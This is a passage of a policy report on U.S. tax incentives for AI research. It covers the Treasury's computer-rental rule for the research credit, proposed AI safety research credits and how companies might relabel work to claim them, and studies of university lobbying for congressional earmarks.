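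The Treasury does not appear to have answered in public by early December 2026.

### Renting or owning

Leahey thinks the Treasury wrote the conditions to stop a company from renting its own computers back to itself. A company might sell its machines to a friendly firm, have them moved to another site and claim the credit on the rent. The primary user condition denies the credit in that case, but it may also deny it to a company that is buying a real service and wants machines to itself for security or speed.

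He would replace it with a test of who owns the hardware in substance. The Treasury would presume that a company is buying a service if the provider owns, operates and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the company's premises and bears the burdens of ownership. The IRS could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the company bears the risk of the hardware losing value. Evidence that the provider sells similar capacity to unrelated customers would support the company's case but not decide it.

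OpenAI's own contracts show how hard this test could be to apply. The company has agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Warren, 2026). When a customer reserves chips for three months, the provider bears the risk that they will lose value afterwards, but a customer that promises to pay for most of the chips' useful life takes on much of that risk, even if the provider owns them. OpenAI's partners also carry real risk, since Warren reports that they have borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. In a letter to the White House, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote of "our flagship Stargate campus" in Abilene, Texas (Lehane, 2025). That phrase has no force in tax law, but an auditor applying Leahey's test would have to read the contracts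 behind it. Leahey expects his version to be easier to administer. It probably would be for short rentals, but for the largest contracts, disputes would shift from the meaning of "computer" to who bears which risk.

### The case against a wider subsidy

A research tax credit is meant to encourage research that would not otherwise happen. OpenAI's computing costs grew more than a thousandfold between 2017 and 2026 without any change to the rule. A change that covered existing contracts would mostly pay for spending the company had already committed to. The Treasury could reduce that waste by applying a new rule only to contracts signed after it took effect.

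Congress kept computer rental in the credit in 1986 with small businesses in mind, a reason that also applies poorly to a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in cloud contracts. KPMG's team replies that the statute covers "any amount" paid for the right to use computers, with no limit on size, location or ownership. That is correct, but Congress also explicitly authorized the Treasury to write the conditions.

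Tax breaks already lower the cost of data centres. A cloud provider can generally deduct the full cost of new equipment in its first year, and can deduct interest on its debt. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* describes the tax treatment of debt as a subsidy for AI data centres that encourages borrowing and adds to financial risk. Providers may pass some of these savings on to tenants as lower rent. A wider research credit would then further reduce tenants' costs for the same machines.

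Leahey answers that the credit exists to support research and that computing is now one of its main inputs. If a company can claim for engineers and shared machines but not for reserved machines, tax law influences a technical choice for no good reason. This is a fair argument for treating different kinds of rental alike, but it does not show that computing needs more support in total.

A dispute over Meta makes the comparison harder. Meta has claimed the credit for data centres by telling the IRS that they are experimental "pilot models", according to a letter that seven Democratic senators sent the company in October 2026. Gioino (2026) reported in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* that the senators put Meta's research credits at $700 million in 2023, $2 billion in 2024 and nearly $4 billion in 2025. Those totals cover all of Meta's research, so the senators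 asked how much of each came from chips, computing equipment and other data centre materials. Meta says the facilities require real experimentation. Steve Wamhoff of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group that often criticises corporate tax breaks, disagrees in the institute's *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*.

If the IRS accepts Meta's position, a company could earn the credit on chips it owns while a competitor earned nothing on chips it rents. OpenAI would then have good grounds to complain about unequal treatment. If the IRS rejects Meta's position, OpenAI would have little basis for that complaint.

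### What a change could be worth

A hypothetical developer's wages, supplies and other undisputed research costs averaged $1 billion a year over the past three years and rise to $3 billion this year. The cost of the computing it reserves for research averaged $2 billion a year over the same period and rises to $6 billion. The table applies the simplified formula, which sets the credit at 14 percent of the amount by which this year's costs exceed half the earlier average.

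| | Reserved computing left out | Reserved computing counted in all years |
|---|---|---|
| This year's qualifying costs | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| Average of the previous three years | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Credit this year | $350 million | $1.05 billion |
| Credit three years later, if spending stays level | $210 million | $630 million |

The new rule is worth $700 million this year, or nearly 12 percent of the computing bill. Once spending levels off, it is worth $420 million a year, or 7 percent. The formula rewards growth, so it favours AI, where costs are rising fast. If the developer could count computing in this year's costs but not in earlier years', it would gain another $140 million, which is why the law requires companies to count the same kinds of costs in every year.

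The credit is worth slightly less than these figures suggest. A company must either reduce its research deductions by the amount of the credit or accept a credit 21 percent smaller, which would cut the $700 million to about $553 million.

A company also needs a tax bill to use the credit against. The credit is not refundable, so a company without taxable profit carries it forward for up to 20 years. Small start-ups can use some of it against payroll tax instead, but OpenAI is far too big to qualify. OpenAI spent more than $34 billion in 2025, including over $19 billion on research and development, and its net loss grew eightfold, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). In late 2025 it projected that it would make its first profit in 2030, as Warren notes.

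If the developer in the example had to wait four years to use its extra $700 million in credits, they would be worth about $515 million today, discounted at 8 percent a year. The wait could be longer, because a company can also carry forward its losses, which would reduce its taxable income in the first profitable years. Unused credits still have some value to investors who expect the company to become profitable. OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public in the same month that it wrote to the Treasury.

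Companies that rent computing on a huge scale, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would gain the most from a rule about renting. Profitable companies such as Google and Meta would gain less because they own much of their computing. Drug companies, carmakers and others that reserve cloud machines for research would also benefit.

### Safety research under the rule

The three rental conditions and the four-part test do not distinguish safety research from other work, so public money supports whatever mix the company has chosen.

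In the example, if the developer uses 5 percent of its reserved research computing for safety, $35 million of the extra $700 million relates to safety research and $665 million to everything else. At 20 percent, the safety share would be $140 million. The developer has no reason to change the mix, because the discount is the same for safety research and everything else, and it can spend the tax saving however it likes.

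Safety projects that need a lot of computing would gain most. For example, costs would fall more for a team that trains many models to compare safeguards than for one that studies a few models closely. Universities and charities generally pay no income tax, so outside safety researchers who work there would get nothing from the change, even where computing costs limit their work.

### Who takes part in tax rulemaking

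Lawyers in the Treasury's Office of Tax Policy and the IRS's Office of Chief Counsel would write any new version of the rule. They normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. Treasury and the IRS issued 231 final tax regulations between January 2017 and March 2026, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

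Before any of that, somebody has to persuade officials to take up the subject. Each year the Treasury and the IRS publish a Priority Guidance Plan, a list of the tax questions they intend to work on, and they ask the public for suggestions. They received 544 suggestions for the plans from 2017 to 2025, between 51 and 105 for each plan. Some proposed regulations attract tens of thousands of comments, so a well-argued letter has less competition at this early stage.

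GAO used a language model to sort the suggestions for the 2025–26 plan by subject and found five main themes: housing, renewable energy, retirement accounts, digital assets and employee benefits. The plan included projects on all five, so officials and letter-writers had similar priorities, though officials might have chosen some of these subjects without the suggestions.

Four letters for the 2026–27 plan give an idea of who writes. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Recommendations for Items to be Included on the 2026–2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026), an eight-page letter from the country's largest business lobby, urged officials to "maintain close liaison with the business community" all year. It asked for guidance on the evidence companies need to support a research credit claim, but did not mention computer rental. Alliance for Competitive Taxation's *Response to Notice 2026-23* (2026),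 from a coalition of large companies, concentrated on foreign income. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2026) asked about foreign currency rules, among other things. The Defense of Freedom Institute (2026), a policy group rather than a business group, wanted rules for a new scholarship tax credit. An AI safety group could write in too. Each of these letters came from an organisation that knew the process and had staff to follow it, though four letters are too few to describe everyone who writes.

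The IRS had asked for suggestions by 29 May, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues Notice for Public Recommendations for 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026). OpenAI wrote two or three weeks later. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) reported that the plan came out on 29 September with 121 projects. It is unclear whether the computer rental rule is among them. A place on the list would not guarantee a quick result, since the 2025–26 plan had no deadlines for finishing its projects.

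If the Treasury proposes a change, critics can comment, but GAO found weaknesses in the process. The IRS holds a hearing in Washington when someone requests one, and people elsewhere can join only by telephone. The agency has no policy for handling mass comments or comments written with AI. GAO made six recommendations on these and other matters, and the Treasury disagreed with four.

The White House might not examine the cost closely either. Under an agreement revived in July 2025, its regulatory office reviews tax rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, not counting the effect on tax revenue. A wider credit could therefore cost the Treasury several hundred million dollars a year and stay below the threshold if companies did little additional research. The office could still review the rule on other grounds, such as a novel question of law or policy. In four regulations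 that GAO examined in detail, officials did compare alternative designs, and as a result they made new tax benefits easier to claim. Those four may not be typical, because GAO picked them partly because the analysis had influenced the outcome.

The Treasury can also move much faster than this. On 18 February 2026 it granted the minimum-tax relief that companies were still seeking in mid-January. It used a notice, a form of guidance that does not require public comment first, as Bloomberg Tax's *Treasury Addresses How R&D Move, Corporate Book Tax Interact* (2026) reported. Meta alone recorded a benefit of $8.03 billion, according to Gioino. Removing the primary user condition would require amending the regulation, but in the meantime the Treasury could issue a notice explaining how it interprets "primary user".

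### The October 2025 request for a data centre credit

OpenAI made a much larger request on 27 October 2025, eight months before its letter on computer rental. In reply to a White House consultation, Lehane urged the administration to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI servers, parts for the electricity grid and more of the chip supply chain. Congress had created the credit at 25 percent of a company's investment and later raised it to 35 percent.

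| | Computer rental rule, June 2026 | Chip-factory credit, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could grant it | The Treasury | Congress |
| What it would cover | Rented computing used for research | Data centres, servers and grid equipment, whatever their use |
| Rate | 14 percent of costs above half the earlier average | 35 percent of the investment |
| Who would claim it | The company that rents | The owner of the facility |
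| Without a taxable profit | The company waits | The owner can ask for cash |

Lehane wrote that OpenAI's six planned sites would involve more than $400 billion of investment over three years. If all of it qualified, the credit would come to $140 billion, about three-quarters of what Congress's estimators expect the research credit to cost for all companies over five years. The true figure would be lower, because no definition would cover all the spending and Congress might exclude sites already under construction. Much of the credit would go first to partners that own the buildings and chips, and OpenAI would benefit to the extent that they charged it less.

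Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported the request on 7 November. Two days earlier, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for financing chips. After a public outcry, Altman wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. Warren objected that he had not ruled out support for the industry as a whole and asked him what forms of public help OpenAI would accept.

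Leahey, who later backed the change to the rental rule, opposed this request in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025). He objected that taxpayers would pay for private infrastructure that already receives state and local tax breaks. He wanted Congress to attach conditions to any credit, including reports on energy use, disclosure of other tax deals and repayment if the promised jobs were not created. His two positions are consistent, since he saw the rental rule as a faulty definition in an existing credit and the data centre credit as a new subsidy. But he did not ask for similar conditions on the rental change, which could also be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to a single developer.

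## Proposed tax credits for AI safety research

A wider rule on computer rental would make all of a developer's research cheaper. To favour safety research, Congress would need a separate credit with its own definition of what qualifies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, proposed one in March 2025. Law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel proposed another in a 2026 journal article.

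Neither plan came from a developer. Both rest on the argument that developers spend too little on safety because they earn the profits from powerful models while the public bears most of the risk. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* that tens to hundreds of times more money goes to making AI systems powerful than to making them safe. ARI cites OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later.

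### Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan

Under the two-page outline in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer would receive a credit worth 25 percent of its spending in eight areas:

- security, meaning protection against attacks and unauthorised access
- alignment, or making AI systems act in line with human values
- safety, which covers robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
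- transparency, including ways to interpret and explain what a model does
- governance, such as oversight frameworks and risk management
- data privacy
- bias and fairness
- collaboration between people and AI.

To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where security required them, and maintain a public, up-to-date safety policy covering subjects such as risk assessment, human oversight and incident response. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel's longer explanation for the group, adds that a developer should state what it would do if a model crossed a dangerous capability threshold. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

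The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit. They "may consult" other agencies on the definitions, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition.

Haykel illustrates the formula with a hypothetical developer that has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He calls a quarter of that spending, $10 million, the "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. Exempting $10 million of income would save the developer $2.1 million in tax, while a $10 million credit would save it the full amount. The group calls its proposal a credit throughout, so it probably means the full $10 million. Haykel also applies the 25 percent to all $40 million, even though the developer qualifies only by spending more than it did the year before.

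He suggests the government could pay loss-making companies the credit in cash or let them sell it to another company. OpenAI could then collect the credit immediately, which it cannot do with the general research credit.

### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would combine a credit for safety research with tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, also included escalating tax penalties, which are not among the three mechanisms in the published article's abstract.

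Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, gave more detail on the draft in a review. Qualifying spending would include alignment research, tests of how well a model withstands attack, methods for interpreting a model's decisions, and training staff in secure design. Eyal and Arbel wanted to start with broad categories that officials could verify, then refine them as the field matured. Buyers would earn their credit on products that met standards from a body such as NIST or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A developer would lose benefits it had already received if its system later caused a significant safety failure.

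*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), a short essay, suggests a tax credit for businesses that choose a certified model, perhaps 10 percent on each token, the small unit of text by which developers usually charge. Certification would cover features that customers may not pay for on their own, such as resistance to deceptive behaviour and safeguards against autonomous misuse. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

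### Neither plan has become law

ARI wanted its credit in the 2025 budget reconciliation package, a kind of bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Axios reported in March 2025 that the group was about to start lobbying Republicans, who had almost no interest in new AI rules but might accept a financial incentive. Congress passed the package that July without the credit. Neither plan appears to have become a standalone bill by early December 2026.

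Related ideas are still being discussed. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions on policy questions, asked whether the United States or Britain would enact a tax incentive before 2029 for companies whose models pass an independent security audit.

The political case for credits has weakened since April 2026, when Arbel argued that incentives were realistic at a time of little appetite for mandates. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that by December, members of Congress were preparing to take up AI safety and regulation in the new session, and that 91 percent of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll wanted the country to establish safety guardrails. A credit might still be useful alongside rules, as Arbel also argues, but it is no longer obviously the only measure that could pass.

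### Where the definition could stretch

Much AI safety work also improves the product. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots less likely to give harmful replies and better at following instructions. A company could describe all of that training as alignment. Testing a model for misuse protects the public, but a developer may also need the tests to win business customers. Security research can stop criminals from stealing a model, one of the company's most valuable assets. Work on "human-AI collaboration" could include designing a better chat window.

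Economic theory gives some idea of how much of this work companies would do without a tax credit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. More safety training makes such accidents rarer, so the agencies will pay more for a safer model, and the developer profits from investing in safety even though it bears none of the accident costs.

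But the developer may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. A credit could help close that gap, though it would also pay for training that the developer already found profitable. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, for which customers' willingness to pay is probably a much weaker incentive.

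Some qualifying work might make companies harder to regulate. ARI's list includes safety, privacy and fairness, and *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) examines how companies can use technologies presented as tools for these purposes to avoid existing rules or influence future ones.

A developer could also time its spending to claim a larger credit. A company that spends a steady $100 million a year on safety research would get nothing from ARI's credit, because its spending never exceeds the previous year's. If it alternated between $50 million and $150 million, it would do the same amount of research but collect $37.5 million every second year under Haykel's formula.

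The largest developers could easily supply the safety policy. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish such policies. ARI lists the subjects a policy must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them. Each developer would choose its own danger thresholds, and could relax one and still have a policy.

Officials would settle most of these questions after Congress passed the law. The Treasury would probably invite comments on its definitions, a process companies have used to get the discovery test removed from the general credit. The Treasury could consult NIST for technical knowledge but would not have to, and NIST works closely with industry. Company employees also sit on many of the committees that write ISO standards.

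If officials based the credit's definition of safety research on what developers already do, it might leave out neglected subjects. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey of companies' published work, found nine papers on safety evaluations and none on multi-agent safety, which concerns groups of interacting AI systems. The survey recommends that other funders support different research from what the companies pursue, whereas a tax credit subsidizes projects the companies choose.

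### Relabelling $300 million

Suppose a developer spent $100 million on safety research last year and spends the same this year. It also has $300 million of existing work on instruction-following and product testing, which it has never counted as safety research. This year its tax department classifies this work as alignment and robustness research, although the developer has hired nobody and started no new projects.

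Under Haykel's formula, the relabelled work earns a credit of 25 percent of $300 million, or $75 million. It also raises the reported total to $400 million, well above last year's $100 million, so the original safety research now qualifies and earns another $25 million. The public therefore pays $100 million in credits without getting any new research.

The result depends on how Congress writes the baseline rule. The table compares this developer with an honest one that also spent $100 million last year, adds $20 million of new research and relabels nothing.

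| Rule | Credit for relabelling $300 million | Credit for $20 million of new research |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent of all qualifying spending, if it exceeds last year's (Haykel's formula) | $100 million | $30 million |
| 25 percent of the increase only | $75 million | $5 million |
| 25 percent of the increase, with last year's spending recounted under the new labels | Nothing | $5 million |

Even when nobody cheats, Haykel's formula costs the public $30 million for $20 million of new research, more than a grant covering the full cost. The formula would also pay the developer repeatedly for the relabelled work. If the developer reported just $1 million more each year, it would collect about $1 billion over the credit's ten-year life.

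ARI says its credit should complement existing incentives but does not say whether the same spending could also earn the general research credit. If it could, the $300 million might earn another $21 million a year under that credit's simplified formula.

A developer that claimed the tax credit by relabelling other work as safety research could spend the money on anything, including more powerful models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) used an economic model to study how subsidies affect safety when developers compete. Subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often made the outcome safer, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more could often make it worse. Credits for relabelled work would go to whichever company had the most work to relabel, regardless of how much it cared about safety.

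### Testing the safeguards

Haykel says the baseline ensures that the credit rewards new investment, but this is true only if the credit covers just the increase over the baseline and the company counts its spending in earlier years the same way, as the general research credit requires. ARI's outline contains neither rule. Even with both rules, the credit would reward product work that was growing anyway. If the developer's spending on instruction-following rose from $200 million to $300 million, the $100 million increase would earn $25 million in credit, even if the company had planned it for commercial reasons.

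A strict baseline also gives honest companies little reward for lasting increases in safety spending. A developer that permanently raised its safety budget by $20 million a year would earn $5 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, or 2.5 percent of the extra $200 million it spent over ten years. Congress could soften this by comparing each year's spending with an average of several earlier years, but companies could then also claim the credit for relabelled work for longer.

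Outside researchers who read a developer's papers could notice that a supposed safety project was really product development, but they would find it harder to judge its cost. A paper on instruction-following might describe experiments costing $2 million while the company claimed the credit for $300 million of training. ARI would let officials set the standard for publications, and security redactions could hide the details needed to check a claim. The public would still get something for its money if the company published useful methods that it would otherwise have kept secret.

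Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's customer incentive depends on outside certification of the product rather than of the developer's research spending, so relabelling research would not increase it. But if every leading model passed on the first day, the incentive would mostly reward existing customers. Buyers of $5 billion of certified services would collect $500 million at Arbel's illustrative rate, even if the developer had done no new safety research. Companies would then have a strong interest in keeping the certification standard low.

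An auditor could catch simple relabelling by comparing this year's claim with last year's project descriptions, payroll and computing records. If the auditor rejected $200 million of the $300 million, the credit would fall by $50 million. Mislabelled new projects would be harder to catch, because the company could describe them as safety research from the start. Arbel supports both audits and attestation, in which someone formally vouches for a claim. ARI's outline requires neither, although the IRS could audit the credit like any other tax claim.

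Recapture, or taking back the credit after a safety failure, would give a developer some reason to be careful, but it would seldom punish relabelling. A company that mislabelled its research and had no such failure would keep the money. With a 5 percent chance of a failure that cost it the full $75 million, its expected loss would be only $3.75 million.

Ordinary tax enforcement would address the false claim more directly. If the IRS rejected the claim, the company would repay the $75 million and might owe a 20 percent penalty, or $15 million. Ignoring interest and legal fees, relabelling would still pay on average unless the IRS caught it more than 83 percent of the time. The company might also avoid the penalty by showing that its reading of a vague definition was reasonable.

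### How the proposers reply

Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety work from capability work the most serious objection to safety subsidies, and he acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable. He answers that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be "economically irrational" and would risk their reputations.

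That is a reasonable point about diverting money, but a company can relabel work it is already doing without diverting any. Its tax department only has to read the definition generously. Companies have good reason to do that for $75 million, and their advisers would consider it part of the job. Meta claims that its data centres are experimental "pilot models", which senators dispute. This suggests that a large developer will defend a broad reading even if doing so does some damage to its reputation. Arbel cites no evidence that reputation has restrained research credit claims.

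His other answers are about design. An automatically generated summary of the 2025 draft on Arbel's website mentions detailed records, emerging industry benchmarks and the IRS's experience evaluating research claims. The IRS does have that experience, but Narotzki writes that Eyal and Arbel accept that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge AI safety claims and companies may lobby for weaker standards. ARI's baseline and publication rules are also untested.

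Arbel's main example of a tax incentive redirecting research is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of drugs for these diseases won approval in the following decades. Drug companies already had plenty of money, so Arbel thinks the credit changed what they chose to work on, and he expects a safety credit to do the same inside AI companies. He says OpenAI's safety team received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20 percent.

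The drug example is encouraging, but the 1983 law also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the results can't all be attributed to the tax credit. Officials could also check whether a drug treated a rare disease and whether it worked. Eyal and Arbel recognise that AI safety has no such clear endpoint. OpenAI's broken promise shows that safety teams can lose out to other teams for computing power, but it doesn't show that a 25 percent discount would have changed the decision. The discount would do even less if the real shortage were of skilled researchers.

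Eyal and Arbel reply that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work. They are right that a credit can be worth having despite some abuse. If Congress paid 25 percent of only the reported increase, the credit would cost no more than a grant covering all the new safety research, provided that research made up at least a quarter of the increase. The developer that relabelled $300 million would have to add $100 million of new research to meet that condition.

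## Congressional earmarks for university research

Congress names the recipient, amount and purpose of each earmark, so there is no definition for a company to interpret broadly. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NIST, the federal standards agency, $405.3 million to pass on to named research projects, nearly a third of the agency's main research account. Several of those projects concern AI. Companies cannot receive earmarks, so a developer would need to partner with a university to benefit.

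Universities began seeking earmarks in the late 1970s, when the president of Tufts University hired two lobbyists, Kenneth Schlossberg and Gerald Cassidy, to find federal money for a centre on nutrition and ageing. The two later sold the same service to other universities. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) reports that academic earmarks grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001, about a tenth of federal funding for university research. Universities' spending on lobbying rose from $23 million in 1998 to $62 million in 2003, according to Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005).

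### From request to payment

A university that wants an earmark has about a year's work ahead of it.

1. **The university picks a project.** In January, administrators and their lobbyist rank possible requests by their chance of success. They usually approach the university's own representative or senators.
2. **A member of Congress adopts it.** For fiscal 2027 each House member could submit 20 requests across all eligible accounts, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Appropriations Guidance* (2026). A laboratory therefore competes for a place with police cars and sewers. Members' offices look for evidence of local support, such as a city council resolution.
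3. **An appropriations subcommittee decides.** The subcommittee for commerce, justice and science handles NIST. The House committee publishes its list on the day members first meet to amend the bill.
4. **The two chambers agree on a final list.** It appears as a table in an explanatory statement, next to the names of the members who asked for each project. Section 4 of the 2026 law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives that statement effect over how agencies allocate the money. The president signed the law on 23 January 2026.
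5. **The agency pays.** Oregon's senators describe an earmark as a type of federal grant, subject to the normal rules on purchasing and matching funds (Wyden and Merkley (2026), in *Oregon Fiscal Year 2027 Community-initiated Project Guidance*). An agency may ask the university for a proposal and can sometimes reject it.

No panel of scientists compares an earmarked project with others at any stage. NIST has to give earmarked projects the same oversight it gives its other outside partners, but only after Congress has chosen them.

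### The ban, the return and the present rules

Companies used to receive earmarks as well. In 2005 Representative Randy Cunningham pleaded guilty to taking $2.4 million in bribes, much of it from defence contractors he had helped win federal money. The House Appropriations Committee stopped approving earmarks to for-profit companies in March 2010, and both chambers stopped approving earmarks altogether in 2011.

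Congress brought earmarks back in 2021 as Community Project Funding in the House and Congressionally Directed Spending in the Senate. It left them out of the spending law for fiscal 2025 and restored them for 2026.

For-profit recipients are still ineligible for community project funding, according to the Office of Rep. Evans' *FY2027 Community Project Funding Resource Guide*. For fiscal 2027, the House committee also limited non-profit eligibility for NIST projects to colleges and universities, according to the Office of Rep. Friedman's *FY27 CPF Resource Guide* (2026). This matters for AI safety because small non-profit groups do much of the field's independent research. In 2026 a housing charity in California could still receive about $1 million from NIST for an AI laboratory. For 2027, both independent safety groups and AI developers would have needed a university to apply through the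 House for them.

Members must post each request on their websites, with the recipient's name and address, the amount and the reason for the project. They must also certify that neither they nor their immediate families have a financial interest in it. Congress's audit agency, GAO, checks a sample of the projects afterwards, according to the Office of Rep. Sylvia Garcia's *Community Project Funding Guidance*. Each request covers one year, so a university that wants funding for another year has to apply again.

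### What universities got for their lobbying

De Figueiredo and Silverman chose universities because their lobbying is unusually easy to measure. A 1995 law made universities disclose what they spent on lobbying, and each earmark has a recipient and a dollar value. As non-profits, universities also can't fund political campaigns. In other industries, campaign contributions make it hard to isolate the effect of lobbying.

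The study covered 2,382 non-profit colleges and universities from 1997 to 1999. Few of them lobbied. Those that did spent an average of $125,726 a year and received an average of $1.92 million in earmarks, or about $15 for every dollar. That simple ratio is misleading, because some of the universities would have received money anyway. The researchers therefore estimated a formula, shown here in simplified form:

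Earmark = a + b₁ ln(L) + b₂H + b₃S + b₄H ln(L) + b₅S ln(L) + other factors

L is the university's lobbying spending, and ln is the natural logarithm, which means each extra dollar has a smaller effect than the one before. H is 1 if the university's House member sits on the House Appropriations Committee and 0 otherwise, and S is defined the same way for its senators and the Senate committee. b₂ and b₃ measure the effect of having a committee member without any lobbying, while b₄ and b₅ measure how much more effective lobbying is when the university has such a member. The other factors include enrolment, medical schools, the quality of departments and the local population.

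When the researchers left out b₄ and b₅, lobbying appeared to pay off for every university, and one that spent the average amount appeared to get back $7.88 in earmarks per dollar. When they included those terms, the return for a university without a committee member fell to 60 cents per dollar, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under the full formula, a university that spent $125,726 on lobbying and was average in other respects could expect $110,000 in earmarks with no committee member, $1.6 million with only a senator on the committee and $2.9 million with only a House member.

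Universities that lobby may differ from others in ways the formula misses. One with an unusually good project, for example, might both lobby harder and receive more. De Figueiredo and Silverman addressed this with instrumental variables, factors that affect lobbying but should have no other effect on earmarks. One was the overhead rate, the percentage that the government adds to a university's research grants for buildings and administration. A higher rate gives the university more money for lobbying and more reason to want an earmark, and legislators are unlikely to know the rate. The other was the previous year's lobbying. Congressional staff had told the researchers that each year's decisions start afresh, so the previous year's lobbying should be linked to new earmarks only because it predicts the current year's lobbying.

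Universities with expensive laboratories may have high overhead rates and also ask for larger earmarks, though the controls for medical schools and doctoral programmes help with that. A lobbyist's friendships on the committee probably last longer than a year, so the previous year's lobbying may also affect current earmarks directly. Dropping it as an instrument roughly doubled the estimated effects. The main estimates were $11 to $17 in earmarks per dollar of lobbying with a senator on the committee and $20 to $36 with a House member, but the highest estimates across all tests were $68 and $77, respectively.

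Changes in committee membership offer a rough check on the statistical results. North Carolina lost its Senate committee seat after the 1998 election, and its universities' earmarks fell by half in 1999 even though they lobbied more. Arizona gained a seat, and the average earmark there rose 41 percent with no change in lobbying. Arkansas's universities, however, received more after their senator retired. Two of the three cases support the argument, but with so few cases, it depends mostly on the statistical results.

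### Two versions of the result

The published article, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), has the same title but reports the result in percentages.

| University's position | Working paper, 2002 | Published article, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator on the committee | $11 to $17 per lobbying dollar, on average | 10 percent more lobbying brings 3.5 percent more earmarks |
| House member on the committee | $20 to $36 per lobbying dollar, on average | 10 percent more lobbying brings 2.8 percent more earmarks |
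| Neither | About zero | Little or nothing |

The 2002 figures are averages over everything a university spends on lobbying, while the 2006 figures describe the effect of spending a little more, and the two can differ greatly. Under the 2002 formula, most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand dollars. A university with a senator on the committee would gain less than $100,000 by doubling its lobbying from $130,000 to $260,000. The working paper put the return on the last dollar spent at $1.00 with a senator and $1.29 with a House member.

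The ranking of the House and Senate also seems to reverse between the two versions, probably because a given percentage of a larger earmark is worth more. For the average lobbying university, a 10 percent increase in lobbying spending is about $12,600. Applying the 2006 percentages to the earmarks predicted in 2002 gives about $4.50 in earmarks for each extra dollar with a senator and $6.40 with a House member. This calculation is only approximate because it mixes two models, but it suggests that universities with the right representation could have profited from lobbying more, whereas the working paper had found that those already lobbying were spending about the right amount.

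In both versions, lobbying pays when the university's own legislator helps write the spending bill. The return is much lower than the $220 per dollar estimated for the 2004 tax holiday, but the evidence is better because the study compared universities that lobbied with universities that did not. The data are more than 25 years old and predate the moratorium, the limit on requests and today's disclosure rules, all of which may have changed the return.

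### What the money did for research

Supporters say earmarks help less famous universities build the laboratories they need to compete for ordinary grants. Payne, in *Do Congressional Earmarks Increase Research Output at Universities?*, tested this with data on 217 research and doctoral universities between 1980 and 1998. Most of the money went into buildings, institutes and equipment, which take years to yield research, so Payne added up each university's earmarks over time and compared changes in the total with changes in the number of articles it published.

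An extra $1 million in earmarks led to between 21 and 42 more articles, an annual increase of 8 to 14 percent, but citations per article fell by 9 to 57 percent. Earmarks for agricultural research, many of them for small projects, had no detectable effect on either measure. Payne concluded that earmarks increase the quantity of research, lower its quality and achieve less than peer-reviewed funding.

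The range for citations is wide enough that earmarks may not have reduced a university's total citations. If a university publishes 10 percent more articles and each attracts 9 percent fewer citations, the total stays about the same. At the other end of the range, it falls by more than half. Payne's two sources of earmark data also agreed poorly. The study counted journal articles, but AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so its results may not apply to AI.

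### AI projects in the NIST lists

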